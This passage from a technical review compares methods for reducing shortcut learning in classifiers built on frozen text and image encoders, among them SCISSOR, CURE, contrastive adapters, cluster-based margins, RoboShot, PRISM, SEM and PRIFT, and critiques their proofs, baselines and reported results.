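6. Stop when the Hopkins statistic, a measure of how clustered the data are, levels off near 0.5, the value for data without clusters.
7. Freeze the module and train a linear head on its outputs.

The loss for a triplet (a, p, n) is

max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + 0.2),

where d is cosine distance, or 1 minus cosine similarity. It is zero once a is at least 0.2 closer to p than to n. If the two distances are 0.3 and 0.4, the loss is 0.1.

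Suppose the anchor is a positive food review from the shop. The positive example is then a positive furniture review, the intermediate example is another positive food review, and the negative example is a furniture complaint nine times out of ten. The four triplets are:

| Reference | Should be closer | Should be further away | Could topic alone satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | Positive | Negative | No, both are about furniture |
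| Anchor | Intermediate | Negative | Yes |
| Intermediate | Positive | Negative | No, both are about furniture |
| Anchor | Positive | Intermediate | No, topic makes the wrong one closer |

An ordinary triplet loss ignores clusters and draws any example with the same label as the positive. For the same anchor, 81% of its triplets would contain two food reviews and a furniture complaint, so separating the reviews by topic could satisfy the loss. SCISSOR's sampling also gives more weight to conflicting reviews. The positive examples for the 450 positive food reviews all come from the 50 positive furniture reviews, so each of those 50 appears about nine times per pass.

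The last triplet in the table has a target that resembles within-label erasure. Scale the module's outputs to length 1, and let m₁ and m₂ be the averages for positive food reviews and positive furniture reviews. The average cosine distance is 1 − m₁·m₂ between the two groups, 1 − m₁·m₁ among the food reviews and 1 − m₂·m₂ among the furniture reviews. If half the anchors come from each group, the average loss is at least

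0.2 + ½‖m₁ − m₂‖².

This loss never reaches zero, and it is smallest only when the two averages are equal. TC-LEACE is also designed to make the averages equal, using a formula and shortcut labels. SCISSOR uses clusters instead of shortcut labels, and if one group supplies most of the anchors, the loss can be smallest when the averages differ.

The loss reaches its minimum when all positive reviews map to one point and all negative reviews map to another. An ordinary triplet loss is also zero in that case, so the two methods may produce similar embeddings.

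You can't tell from label balance why a cluster is skewed. In OpenAI's clustering of food reviews, for example, three of the four clusters are skewed because they reflect sentiment, the core feature. SCISSOR limits the damage in such cases by mixing clusters only within a label. SCISSOR also can't help if every positive review is about food. A triplet might pair an anchor from an ice cream cluster with a positive example from a bread cluster, but no triplet would pair food with furniture under the same label.

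### What the two lemmas establish

Yang and colleagues support the method with two lemmas. Lemma 3.1 concerns a differentiable classifier f and two embeddings x and x′ that lie less than α apart. It bounds the difference between their outputs:

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ √u · α · ‖∇f(x)‖ + ½Mα.

Here u is the number of dimensions, the gradient ∇f(x) measures how fast the output changes as x moves, and M is an upper limit on how fast the gradient changes between the two points.

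The idea is sound, but the proof contains errors. The last term of the Taylor expansion should be ½Mα², which exceeds the printed term when α is above 1. The factor √u is unnecessary and makes the bound on the gradient term 28 times looser in 768 dimensions. To show that M is finite, the appendix bounds second derivatives with respect to the network's weights, but the lemma requires them with respect to the embedding. This gap is easy to fill for a linear head that outputs a probability, because M is at most about a tenth of the squared length of the weight vector.

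Lemma 3.2 considers a small region in which one label heavily outnumbers another. It makes three claims about a classifier trained on such data: it tends to predict the majority label there, its expected error on minority examples stays above a positive constant, and that constant grows during training. The proof applies Lemma 3.1 twice to get

P(majority label | minority example) > P(majority label | majority example) − 2√u · α · ‖∇f‖ − Mα.

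Suppose the classifier gives a positive food review a 95% probability of being positive. In 768 dimensions, with α = 0.02, a gradient of length 1 and negligible curvature, the lemma's lower bound is 0.95 − 1.11 = −0.16. No probability is negative, so this bound is uninformative. Without the unnecessary √u, the bound would be 0.91, and the classifier would wrongly label a complaint that close to the review as positive.

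The inequality therefore supports only the claim that a classifier whose output changes slowly must treat near neighbours alike. It doesn't prove that training produces such a classifier. Yang and colleagues argue that majority examples dominate the gradient updates, but they don't derive the first or third claim from this. Training can also make the classifier's output change more steeply between the two labels, which lowers the bound. Because the bound falls as u or M grows, they also conclude that larger models suffer less from shortcuts, but a smaller bound allows fewer errors without guaranteeing them.

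### How much SCISSOR gained, and from what

The experiments give more direct evidence that skewed clusters matter. On GYAFC, a collection of formal and informal sentences, BERT trained on skewed clusters scored about 20 points lower on examples from balanced clusters than on examples like its training data. Training on balanced clusters narrowed this gap to 3 points.

Yang and colleagues then tested SCISSOR with three language models and three image encoders. The other tasks were to classify the sentiment of Yelp reviews, detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and recognise letters in the Not-MNIST collection. All accuracies below were measured on examples from balanced clusters, after training on skewed ones. The ablations replace either SCISSOR's loss with an ordinary triplet loss or its Markov clustering with k-means.

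| Encoder and data | Unrepaired | Ordinary triplet loss | SCISSOR with k-means | SCISSOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, GYAFC | 70.40 | 77.60 | 76.52 | 78.20 |
| RoBERTa, GYAFC | 73.66 | 81.32 | 81.30 | 81.34 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, GYAFC | 89.40 | 89.40 | 89.42 | 89.46 |
| BERT, Yelp | 81.17 | 88.60 | 88.50 | 90.65 |
| RoBERTa, Yelp | 75.76 | 87.70 | 87.78 | 87.79 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Yelp | 95.00 | 94.64 | 94.90 | 95.20 |
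| ViT, chest X-rays | 72.38 | 82.12 | 82.20 | 83.92 |
| Swin, chest X-rays | 84.54 | 86.64 | 87.58 | 88.65 |
| DINOv2, chest X-rays | 68.94 | 72.88 | 72.80 | 73.59 |
| ViT, Not-MNIST | 88.87 | 88.97 | 89.44 | 90.89 |
| Swin, Not-MNIST | 92.72 | 91.00 | 92.72 | 92.74 |
| DINOv2, Not-MNIST | 85.40 | 84.58 | 85.70 | 85.75 |

SCISSOR had the highest accuracy in all twelve rows of the results table, with an average gain of 5.0 points. The ordinary triplet loss, which uses no clusters, accounts for about four fifths of that gain. It gave 7.20 of the 7.80 points for BERT on GYAFC and 11.94 of the 12.03 for RoBERTa on Yelp. On Not-MNIST, however, it gave only 0.10 of the 2.02 points for ViT and lowered the accuracy of the other two encoders. Yang and colleagues report that SCISSOR beats the ordinary loss by about 2 points, but the average difference in their results is 1.1.

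With k-means, the average advantage over the ordinary triplet loss drops to 0.3 points, so most of the gain that depends on clusters disappears. The paper concludes that the choice of clustering algorithm makes little difference, which is true relative to the total gain. If Markov clustering was also used to select the test data, those data may favour it. The results include no measure of variation between runs, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

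It's also unclear what the clusters represent. Yang and colleagues compared them with topics from a standard topic model, using an index that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. They report values from 0.00 to 2.44. Since the index can't exceed 1, they probably multiplied the values by 100, as they did in other tables. The highest agreement is then about 0.02, which hardly supports the clear link they describe between clusters and topics. The food-and-furniture example explains the method well, but the real clusters may have little to do with topic.

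Simpler training methods sometimes came close to SCISSOR. Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features that predict the label equally well in different parts of the data, brought BERT to 77.82% on GYAFC, 0.38 points below SCISSOR, but it lowered Swin's accuracy on chest X-rays from 84.54% to 76.92%.

### The unrepaired baseline

Yang and colleagues froze the encoder when they used SCISSOR, but they don't state whether they also froze it for the unrepaired models. Their learning rate of 0.00003 is typical for fine-tuning a whole language model, and they describe fine-tuning as the usual way to use these encoders. If they fine-tuned the unrepaired models, part of the gain may come from freezing the encoder, and a plain head on the same frozen embeddings might score higher than the first column of the table shows.

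If the baselines also used a frozen encoder, the comparison is closer to the one a user of frozen embeddings needs, but the two systems still differ greatly in size. SCISSOR's module is a transformer layer of width 768, and its attention part alone has about 2.4 million weights. Training the same module with ordinary cross-entropy would show how much its size contributes, but the published ablations don't include this test.

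Not every user would get the full benefit of the transformer layer, either. Attention combines several token vectors, but an embedding service usually returns one vector per text. With a single vector, attention reduces to a fixed linear map, and only the feedforward part can add a nonlinear boundary. If the published experiments used token vectors, the gains may not carry over to single-vector embeddings.

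### CURE: removing a concept and keeping the content

CURE, by Kocak and colleagues, replaces clusters with concept labels, such as "acting" or "plot" for a film review. It trains its parts in the following order:

1. A concept classifier learns to predict the concept from the frozen encoder's output.
2. A small network, the content extractor, changes the embedding so that the concept classifier's predictions are close to uniform.
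3. A reversal network tries to reconstruct the original embedding from the extractor's output. The extractor's loss includes the squared reconstruction error, so discarding too much is costly. The two networks train in turn.
4. A debiasing module processes both the original embedding x and the extracted content x_c, and learns to give them similar outputs. The head trains jointly with this module.

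For the debiasing module ψ, the loss is

max(0, 1 − cos(ψ(x), ψ(x_c)) − M),

where M is a margin that the user sets between 0 and 1. With M = 0.1, the loss is zero once the cosine similarity reaches 0.9. With M = 1, it only has to be zero or more, so much more of the concept can survive. Mapping every input to the same vector would also make the loss zero, but the head couldn't classify such vectors, so the joint training discourages this.

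A second version of the loss pushes the two outputs apart to strengthen the concept's influence. This may help if the link between concept and label will still hold when the classifier is used. For example, most of the IMDB film reviews about humour are positive, and Kocak and colleagues think a classifier may reasonably use that.

CURE uses shortcut labels, although Kocak and colleagues call it unsupervised because no person has to annotate concepts. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o gave every review a one-word concept and merged these into a shorter list. To check the labels, seven people rated each of ten labels per dataset on a five-point scale. All the Yelp ratings were above 3, compared with 70% of the IMDB ratings. A user could also fit LEACE with such labels, but the study compares CURE only with a reweighted loss and with RAZOR, which uses a language model to rewrite the training texts.

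The next table gives accuracy on reviews whose concepts have little association with sentiment.

| Encoder and data | Baseline | CURE | CURE without the reversal network |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, IMDB | 81.67 | 84.00 | 80.83 |
| MPNet, IMDB | 79.33 | 81.50 | 79.83 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 78.83 | 83.50 | 81.33 |
| DistilBERT, Yelp | 89.75 | 92.00 | 91.50 |
| MPNet, Yelp | 89.00 | 90.75 | 90.25 |
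| RoBERTa, Yelp | 89.25 | 91.50 | 79.75 |

CURE's average gain is 2.6 points. It also raised accuracy by 1.3 points on reviews like the training data, so some of the improvement may come from a better classifier in general rather than less reliance on the concept. The baseline and CURE accuracies are all consistent with test sets of 600 IMDB reviews and 400 Yelp reviews, which would give each score a standard error of about 1.5 points. The evidence for any single two-point gain is therefore weak, although all six gains are positive. Kocak and colleagues also describe the baseline as a language model fine-tuned for the task, not a plain head.

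Removing the reversal network lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on Yelp from 91.50% to 79.75%, which is 9.5 points below the baseline. The researchers think the extractor had begun to map all reviews to similar vectors. This prevents the concept from being predicted from the vectors, but it also removes the sentiment. As with global erasure, the risk of losing label information is greatest when the concept and label are associated.

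Even with the reversal network, low losses don't prove that the extractor has removed the concept. Because the concept classifier stays fixed while the extractor trains, the extractor could rotate the embedding space so that the concept lies along directions this classifier barely uses, and the reversal network could undo the rotation exactly. A newly trained classifier would still detect the concept. If the reversal network can reconstruct the original embedding perfectly, the extracted content must still contain all of the embedding's information, including the concept.

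### What happens with a larger language model

The largest language models in these two studies have about a billion parameters. SCISSOR raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B by only 0.06 points on GYAFC and 0.20 on Yelp, partly because the model already did well without it. Yang and colleagues suggest that larger models resist shortcuts because their embeddings are less clustered, but their measurements are mixed. Llama's Hopkins statistic was thousands of times higher than BERT's on Yelp, but it was exactly 0 on GYAFC, which indicates the strongest clustering of all.

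Kocak and colleagues got different results with a Llama 3 model of the same size. Its accuracy on IMDB was 70.67%, lower than that of any of the three smaller encoders, and CURE raised it to 73.83%. On Yelp, CURE raised accuracy from 93.25% to 93.50%. A user therefore can't judge from model size alone whether a repair is worthwhile, and the plain head's worst-group accuracy is a better guide.

### Contrastive adapters

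The idea of pulling together distant examples with the same label predates SCISSOR. Zhang and Ré (2022), in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, applied it to encoders such as CLIP, which place images and text in the same space. CLIP can do zero-shot classification, which means it classifies an image without any training on the task, by choosing the class whose description has the most similar embedding. Zhang and Ré used an adapter, a small network that changes the image embedding before this comparison. It had two layers and about 200,000 to 260,000 weights, around 1% of the size of the models it adapted.

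Training an adapter with ordinary cross-entropy moves each image towards the description of its class. Zhang and Ré noticed that images of the same class could still remain far apart if they came from different groups. They used CLIP's zero-shot mistakes to find such images. Each anchor is an image that CLIP misclassifies, the positives are images of the same class that it gets right, and the hard negatives are the nearest images from other classes. For an anchor a and a positive p, the contrastive loss is

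−log[ exp(s(a, p)/τ) / (exp(s(a, p)/τ) + Σ exp(s(a, n)/τ)) ],

where s is cosine similarity after the adapter, the sum runs over the hard negatives n, and τ controls how strongly the loss focuses on the most similar ones. The loss is small when the anchor is much closer to the positive than to any negative. Training adds ordinary cross-entropy, with the misclassified images repeated until they are as common as the rest.

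Here is the worst-group accuracy with a CLIP ResNet-50:

| Dataset | Zero-shot | Plain head | Plain adapter | Contrastive adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 36.6% | 7.9% | 60.8% | 83.7% |
| CelebA | 74.0% | 11.9% | 36.1% | 90.0% |
| Living-17 | 6.0% | 53.3% | 70.7% | 62.0% |
| CIFAR-10.02 | 39.1% | 51.3% | 68.8% | 60.7% |

On CelebA, ordinary training made performance on the worst group much worse than no training, and the contrastive adapter corrected this. The plain adapter did better on Living-17 and CIFAR-10.02. The groups in Living-17 are types of animal within a class, such as gibbons and gorillas among the apes, while CIFAR-10.02 combines images from two sources. The same pattern of results appeared with a larger CLIP encoder.

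Zhang and Ré suggest that plain adapters work better when the groups are balanced. That fits Living-17 but not CIFAR-10.02, where the largest group of a class has 4,039 images and the smallest has 431. The contrastive adapter seems to suit shortcuts in particular rather than every kind of difference between groups.

The method doesn't need group labels for training, but Zhang and Ré used them on validation data to choose the settings. When the adapter was trained on just 100 Waterbirds images, only one of them from the smallest group, its worst-group accuracy was still 20.8 points above that of zero-shot classification.

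### Existing methods on a frozen encoder, and a cluster-based margin

Most methods for avoiding shortcuts assume that the user can train the whole network. *Mitigating Biases in Blackbox Feature Extractors for Image Classification Tasks* (Basu, Mallick and Babu, 2024) tested several of them with a frozen ResNet-18, training only an adapter and a classifier on its output. ColorMNIST contains handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, and in the version used in the table below, the colour matches the digit in 99.5% of the training images. The ColorMNIST column gives accuracy on images where the colour doesn't match the digit, and the other two columns give worst-group accuracy.

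| Method | How it finds or counters the shortcut | Waterbirds | CelebA | ColorMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 38.90% | 27.20% | 49.09% |
| DebiAN | Searches for groups with unequal error rates | 58.94% | 26.10% | 49.82% |
| BPA | Clusters | 58.70% | 66.71% | 47.84% |
| LfF | Trains a biased model alongside the main one | 66.09% | 13.26% | 71.61% |
| JTT | Mistakes of a first model | 49.84% | 56.25% | 42.86% |
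| GEORGE | Clusters | 59.35% | 42.22% | 48.77% |
| Contrastive adapter | Distant examples of the same class | 67.57% | 78.37% | 65.48% |
| Cluster-based margin | Share of each class in a cluster | 80.29% | 81.61% | 72.56% |

All the methods beat ordinary training on Waterbirds, but their results were inconsistent across datasets. On ColorMNIST, four of the first five methods after ordinary training improved on it by less than a point or did worse. LfF did well on ColorMNIST but lost 14 points on CelebA. Of the older methods, only the contrastive adapter helped substantially on all three datasets.

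The last row is the method that Basu and colleagues proposed. They first train an adapter with a strong penalty on large weights, which makes it rely more heavily on the shortcut. They then use k-means to cluster its outputs, and train a new adapter and classifier with a loss that depends on the clusters. The loss computes the probability of class k from

exp(s · cos(θₖ + mₖ)),

divided by the sum of the same expression over all classes. Here θₖ is the angle between the adapted embedding and the weight vector of class k, s is a scale such as 8, and the margin mₖ is 1 minus the share of class k in the example's cluster.

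In a food cluster with 90% positive reviews, the margins are 0.1 radians for the positive class and 0.9 radians for the negative class. Suppose a review is at an angle of 1 radian to both class vectors, so the classifier scores both classes equally before margins are applied. With s = 8, the loss is 6.2 if the review is negative and 0.002 if it is positive. Without margins, the loss would be 0.69 for either label. A complaint about food therefore has to move much closer to the negative class before its loss becomes small, while praise for food barely affects training.

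Clusters never match the real groups exactly, so Basu and colleagues add random noise to the margins. This raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 78.51% to 81.61%. Varying the margin from cluster to cluster matters far more, since a constant margin of 0.5 gave only 34.44%. The margin itself also contributes, since using the cluster shares to weight an ordinary loss instead gave 69.4%.

Group labels can still help. Training on group-balanced data reached 83.55% on Waterbirds with the same encoder. On a milder version of ColorMNIST, where colour matches digit in 90% of images, deep feature reweighting classified 91.39% of the conflicting images correctly, compared with 81.91% for the cluster-based margin method. But the margin method beat deep feature reweighting by 5.6 points on Waterbirds and 8.3 points on CelebA.

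A repair can also lower worst-group accuracy when ordinary training already works well. With a much stronger image encoder, ViT-H, ordinary training reached 91.1% on the worst group of Waterbirds, compared with 89.17% for the cluster-based margin and 86.12% for the contrastive adapter. On CelebA, ordinary training with the same encoder reached only 6.71%, and the two repairs raised this to 62.93% and 82.23%, respectively. An encoder's results on one task may therefore not hold for another.

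### Choosing the clusters

For a task with two classes, k-means with four to eight clusters is a reasonable start. Basu and colleagues found that results on Waterbirds and CelebA changed little once they used at least four clusters. For ColorMNIST, which has ten digits and ten colours, they chose between 20 and 40. Clustering the frozen embeddings directly avoids the extra training stage, but it lowered worst-group accuracy from 80.29% to 74.92% on Waterbirds and by about one point on CelebA.

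Markov clustering is harder to scale because it compares every pair of examples, so a million reviews require a trillion similarities. Yang and colleagues recommend keeping only approximate nearest neighbours. They describe clustering as a one-time computation, but their procedure repeats it during training. With k-means, clustering a sample may be enough. Basu and colleagues clustered only 1% of the CelebA images, and worst-group accuracy fell by about one point.

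Very small clusters can look skewed by chance. If both labels are equally common, a random group of ten reviews has an 11% chance of containing at least eight with the same label. Yang and colleagues give no threshold for a skewed cluster, so the user should set a minimum size and read some examples from each cluster. If the reviews in a cluster share only an opinion, the cluster reflects the core feature, and giving its few exceptions a large margin may mostly amplify labelling errors.

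### Choosing the module's size

A hidden layer of 128 units is a sensible first choice for a single embedding. Basu and colleagues used this size throughout, and the parameter counts Zhang and Ré report also match it. For a 768-dimensional embedding, this adapter has about 0.2 million weights. CURE's two networks have about 3 million together, and Kocak and colleagues measured roughly 59 milliseconds of training per review, compared with 11 for the baseline.

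A plain adapter of the same size, trained with cross-entropy on the same data, is a necessary baseline because it controls for the module's extra parameters. The ordinary triplet loss is a second useful baseline, because it takes little compute and gave most of SCISSOR's gain. The contrastive adapter's main drawback is training time. In tests by Basu and colleagues, it took 34 minutes to train on Waterbirds and 213 minutes on ColorMNIST, while the cluster-based margin took about one and two minutes, respectively.

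### Deciding when to stop

SCISSOR's stopping rule, which uses the Hopkins statistic, is difficult to apply. The statistic compares the distances from actual examples to their nearest neighbours with the distances from random points in the space to the nearest example. In the version Yang and colleagues use, low values mean strong clustering, and most of their encoders start between about 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶. Some formulas raise each distance to the power of the number of dimensions. With such a formula in 768 dimensions, a value of 10⁻⁸ would mean only that examples are about 2.4% closer to their nearest neighbours than random points are to the nearest example.

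The rule can also conflict with the training objective. If the module eventually maps each label to a single point, the data become extremely clustered again and the statistic moves away from 0.5. Stopping near 0.5 would then end training before the loss reaches its minimum, which may be useful but doesn't show that the shortcut is gone.

Worst-group accuracy on validation data is a more direct criterion. It needs group labels for the validation examples, which Zhang and Ré had. Basu and colleagues used overall accuracy on a small validation set with equal numbers from each group. They didn't use group labels during training, but building such a set requires knowing the groups.

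The size of the validation set also limits how many settings a user can compare. With 25 reviews from each group, a group's score of 80% has a standard error of 8 points, so the best score among many stopping points would mostly reflect chance. The shop should compare only a few settings and keep separate reviews for the final test.

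## Shortcuts known only by a description, or not known at all

People often have a good idea of what the shortcut is, such as the background of a photograph or the style of a text, but lack labels that mark it on each example. If the encoder can embed text, a short description of the shortcut, written by the user or a language model, can replace those labels. The method of Mertia and colleagues needs no description.

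### From a description to a direction

CLIP's zero-shot classifier assigns an image embedding x to the class whose description has the text embedding t with the highest x·t. With two classes, this is a linear head with weights t₁ − t₀, which come from the descriptions rather than from training. The weights can still contain a shortcut, because the embedding of "waterbird" points partly towards water.

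*Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (2023) removes such a shortcut with a projection. The user writes phrases for the shortcut's values, such as "land background" and "water background", and their embeddings become the columns of a matrix A. The projection is

P = I − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ,

which removes every direction that the phrases span. It makes no difference to the predicted class whether the user projects only the class descriptions or the images as well, because (Px)·(Pt) = x·(Pt) for an orthogonal projection. The phrases give only a rough estimate of the direction, so a second version calibrates P with pairs of sentences that differ only in the shortcut and should have similar embeddings afterwards.

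### RoboShot and PRISM: a language model names the shortcut

RoboShot, which Adila, Shin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models*, needs only a description of the task. It asks a language model for the spurious differences between waterbirds and landbirds, and gets an answer such as "water background" and "land background". The difference between the two phrases' embeddings is a harmful direction v. A second question, about the birds' true characteristics, gives a helpful direction u, for example from "short beak" to "long beak". RoboShot then edits the image embedding in two steps:

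x ← x − (x·v / v·v) v

x ← x + (x·u / u·u) u

The paper's example shows why the directions don't have to be exact. Suppose the first coordinate is positive for water and negative for land, and the second is positive for landbirds and negative for waterbirds. A landbird photographed over water has the embedding (0.7, 0.3). The class descriptions are (0.4, −0.6) for waterbirds and (−0.4, 0.6) for landbirds, so "waterbird" scores 0.10, "landbird" scores −0.10, and the bird is misclassified. Now suppose the language model's harmful direction is slightly wrong, at (0.9, 0.1). Removing it still leaves about (−0.02, 0.22), which scores 0.14 for "landbird" and −0.14 for "waterbird". Boosting along (0.1, 0.9) then roughly doubles the second coordinate.

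With a small CLIP model, RoboShot raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 27.9% to 54.4%. Most of the gain came from the removal step. Removal alone reached 50.4%, while boosting alone reached 30.2%. With ALIGN, another image-text encoder, RoboShot lowered worst-group accuracy from 50.3% to 41.0% and average accuracy from 72.0% to 50.9%.

The choice of language model also matters. The 54.4% came from ChatGPT's suggestions, while those from three weaker models gave between 32.4% and 39.9%. On PACS, a benchmark that mixes photographs with drawings and paintings, all three weaker models lowered worst-group accuracy, in one case from 82.1% to 71.9%. Adila and colleagues' conclusion that weaker models still improve on zero-shot classification therefore doesn't hold for all their results.

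Molahasani, Motamedi and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM*, use the language model's knowledge more fully. Given only the class names, the model lists likely shortcuts and then writes scene descriptions that combine every class with every shortcut value. For camels and pandas, these would include a camel among bamboo as well as a camel in the desert. PRISM learns a linear map from the embeddings of these sentences, without using any images. Its loss has two terms:

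- For two sentences with the same class and different shortcut values, the loss is 1 − cos, where cos is their cosine similarity after mapping.
- For two sentences with different classes and the same shortcut value, it is max(0, cos − m). The best margin m in the paper's tests was 0.6.

The trained map applies to both images and class descriptions. PRISM-mini, a version that needs less compute, skips the training and projects out the language model's phrases with the formula above.

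PRISM raised worst-group accuracy from 36.4% to 84.2% on Waterbirds and, using GPT-4o, from 72.8% to 84.0% on CelebA. With Llama 3.2 instead of GPT-4o, worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 72.8% to 58.9%.

PRISM assumes that shortcuts in text resemble those in images. To test this, Molahasani and colleagues had CLIP classify written descriptions of birds in various places. The worst group scored 33.1% in text and 38.3% in real images. They take the similarity as support, but the two scores belong to different groups. The group that scored 33.1% in text scored 87.6% in images, so testing on text can reveal that a shortcut exists without showing which images it will cause CLIP to misclassify.

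### FairerCLIP: the user names it and CLIP guesses the labels

In *FairerCLIP* (Dehdashtian, Wang and Boddeti, 2024), the user names the shortcut and its possible values. CLIP then predicts the class and shortcut value of every training image zero-shot. The method uses these predictions to learn two nonlinear functions, one for image embeddings and one for text embeddings.

It measures dependence on the shortcut by

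Dep(Z, S) = Σⱼ Σ_β Cov²(Zⱼ, β(S)),

where Zⱼ is a coordinate of the new embedding, S is the shortcut, and β runs over a set of functions rich enough to detect nonlinear links. Training maximises

Dep(Z_I, Y) − τ_I Dep(Z_I, S) + Dep(Z_T, Y) − τ_T Dep(Z_T, S) + τ_z Dep(Z_I, Z_T).

The subscripts I and T stand for image and text, and Y is the class. The last term keeps the two kinds of embedding aligned, since zero-shot classification compares them. If one function is fixed, the best choice of the other has a closed form, so the algorithm solves for each in turn. It updates the guessed classes after each round but keeps its original guesses for the shortcut, because the repaired embeddings contain less and less information about the shortcut.

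The penalty on Dep(Z, S) applies across the whole dataset rather than within each class. It is therefore subject to the conflict that He et al. proved for global erasure when the shortcut and the class are associated in the training images.

### SEM: three versions with different amounts of information

*SEM* (Guimard, Bartsch and colleagues, 2026) edits only the embeddings of the class descriptions. It first trains a sparse autoencoder on 8.5 million image captions. This network rewrites an embedding as a list of 16,384 features, few of which are active at once, and then reconstructs the embedding from the list. It is meant to represent "waterbird" and "water" with different active features, even though their directions overlap in the original space.

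For each feature, SEM computes a relevance score R, which is the share of a set of varied neutral sentences that activate the feature less strongly than the class description does. The three versions turn the scores into a multiplier M as follows:

- SEMᵢ has no information about the shortcut. It uses M = R², so features that aren't specific to the class fade. A language model's paraphrases of the class description make R less dependent on the wording.
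- SEM_b also has sentences that describe the shortcut's values. From these it computes a shortcut score B for each feature, and uses M = (1 + R − B)².
- SEM_bi uses both the sentences and the paraphrases.

The edited value of a feature is M times its original value plus (1 − M) times its typical value in the neutral sentences. The decoder then converts the features back into an embedding.

Guimard and colleagues compared several of these methods on one version of CLIP, always by zero-shot classification.

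| Method | Who names the shortcut | Embeddings changed | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | Nobody | None | 39.6% | 78.0% |
| RoboShot | Language model | Images | 48.5% | 81.2% |
| PRISM-mini | Language model | Images and text | 47.7% | 78.5% |
| PRISM | Language model | Images and text | 65.7% | 83.5% |
| SEMᵢ | Nobody | Text | 52.3% | 74.4% |
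| SEM_b | User | Text | 63.1% | 82.4% |
| SEM_bi | User | Text | 68.4% | 82.0% |

PRISM's 65.7% on Waterbirds is far below the 84.2% in its own paper, although the two studies used slightly different versions of CLIP. SEMᵢ did better than zero-shot CLIP on Waterbirds and worse on CelebA. Not every feature that is unspecific to the class is a shortcut, so a method with no information about the shortcut can also weaken features that matter. The same risk appears in SEM_b, where worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds dropped by about 18 points without the multiplier's R term, which protects relevant features.

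These gains are all relative to zero-shot classification. For someone with labelled training images, a plain head is a better baseline. Mertia and colleagues trained one on the same version of CLIP, and it reached 73.7% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds, more than any method in the table. FairerCLIP reached 77.4% in their tests. SEM can't improve a head trained on image embeddings, because it leaves those embeddings unchanged.

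### PRIFT: described shortcuts in text

With a text encoder, the shortcut's description and the inputs are both text, so the user can compare them directly. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Using Latent Space Geometry* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces PRIFT, which does this. In one of the paper's datasets, negative restaurant reviews are mostly in Hemingway's style and positive ones in Shakespeare's. The user writes a sentence describing each style, such as "A text written in the style of Hemingway", and the encoder turns each sentence into a vector v_s of length 1.

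For a review with embedding h and style s, let α = h·v_s, and let ᾱ_s be the average of α over all training reviews in that style. The centred projection is

ĥ = h − λ(α − ᾱ_s)v_s,

where λ sets the strength. If λ is 1, all reviews in the same style end up with the same component along v_s, and everything perpendicular to v_s stays as it was. When nobody has labelled the styles, PRIFT assigns each review to the style whose sentence has the most similar embedding.

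A linear head, initialized with weights based on the embedded sentences, then learns to predict the combination of label and style. Training uses group reweighting, which multiplies the weight of each group g by exp(ηL_g) at each step, where L_g is the group's loss and η is a step size, so that groups with higher loss count for more.

Within each style, α − ᾱ_s averages zero, so PRIFT's centred projection leaves every style's mean embedding unchanged. It removes variation around those means but keeps the differences between them, whereas LEACE makes the means equal. This can make the shortcut easier to read from the embedding. In the earlier example, the embedding has one noisy coordinate for sentiment and one for topic, and sentiment and topic agree in 90% of training reviews. If the topics are known and v_s points along the topic coordinate, the centred projection removes only the noise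 in that coordinate. A least-squares head then relies more on topic, and its accuracy on conflicting reviews falls from 89.9% to 81.3%.

Gao and colleagues argue that the removed deviations are the part of the shortcut that classifiers exploit. In their ablation, they report worst-group accuracy on four datasets. The task in CivilComments is to predict whether an online comment is toxic, and the shortcut is mentions of demographic groups. In the beer reviews, the shortcut is whether the text also discusses appearance or aroma.

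| Training | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Yelp styles | Beer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 57.40 | 67.90 | 81.23 | 90.00 |
| Centred projection only | 65.76 | 73.77 | 87.80 | 82.13 |
| Group reweighting only | 63.42 | 71.42 | 85.55 | 70.03 |
| Both | 74.12 | 79.63 | 91.15 | 93.00 |

On three datasets, projection and reweighting each help, and combining them helps more. On the beer reviews, each alone does worse than plain training, but the combination does three points better. Gao and colleagues suggest that projection first separates the features, so reweighting can then identify the minority examples. This explanation doesn't account for the eight points lost with projection alone. The smallest beer group has only 65 training examples, so results there may be unstable.

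The encoder appears to have stayed frozen, since the paper's appendix lists E5, a general-purpose text encoder, and gives a learning rate only for the linear head. It is less clear whether the encoder was frozen for the plain baseline, which the paper credits to earlier work that may have trained the whole model. If so, the change of model could explain part of the difference between the first two rows.

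The paper also gives inconsistent figures. Worst-group accuracy on CivilComments is 74.12% in the main results and the ablation, 78.12% in the text, and 88.12% in a test of shortcut descriptions written by language models. The claimed improvement of more than 20 points matches 78.12%, but 74.12% is an improvement of only 16.7 points. The 88.12% is hard to reconcile with the 78.19% that PRIFT scored when it had the true shortcut label for every comment. The plain score on the Yelp styles is 85.00% in one table and 81.23% in another.

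A description such as "Short, direct, and concise sentences" worked about as well as the name "Hemingway" as a prompt, so a user who can't name a shortcut can describe it instead.

### Two shortcuts at once

Real data often has more than one shortcut. UrbanCars, a dataset Zhiheng Li and colleagues created in 2023, contains photographs of city cars and country cars with two shortcuts added. City cars usually appear on an urban background beside an urban object, such as a fire hydrant, and country cars on a rural background beside a rural one, such as a cow.

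Mertia and colleagues tested the word-based repairs on this dataset with frozen CLIP embeddings, training a new linear head after each repair. Below, "worst group" means the lowest-scoring group among those where both shortcuts conflict with the class.

| Repair before the linear head | Overall | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain head) | 81.18% | 38.71% |
| RoboShot | 72.40% | 8.06% |
| FairerCLIP | 50.81% | 8.06% |
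| PRISM-mini | 73.79% | 11.29% |
| PRISM | 61.49% | 3.23% |
| PRISM-mini, told the true shortcuts | 76.61% | 20.97% |
| PRISM, told the true shortcuts | 67.94% | 17.74% |

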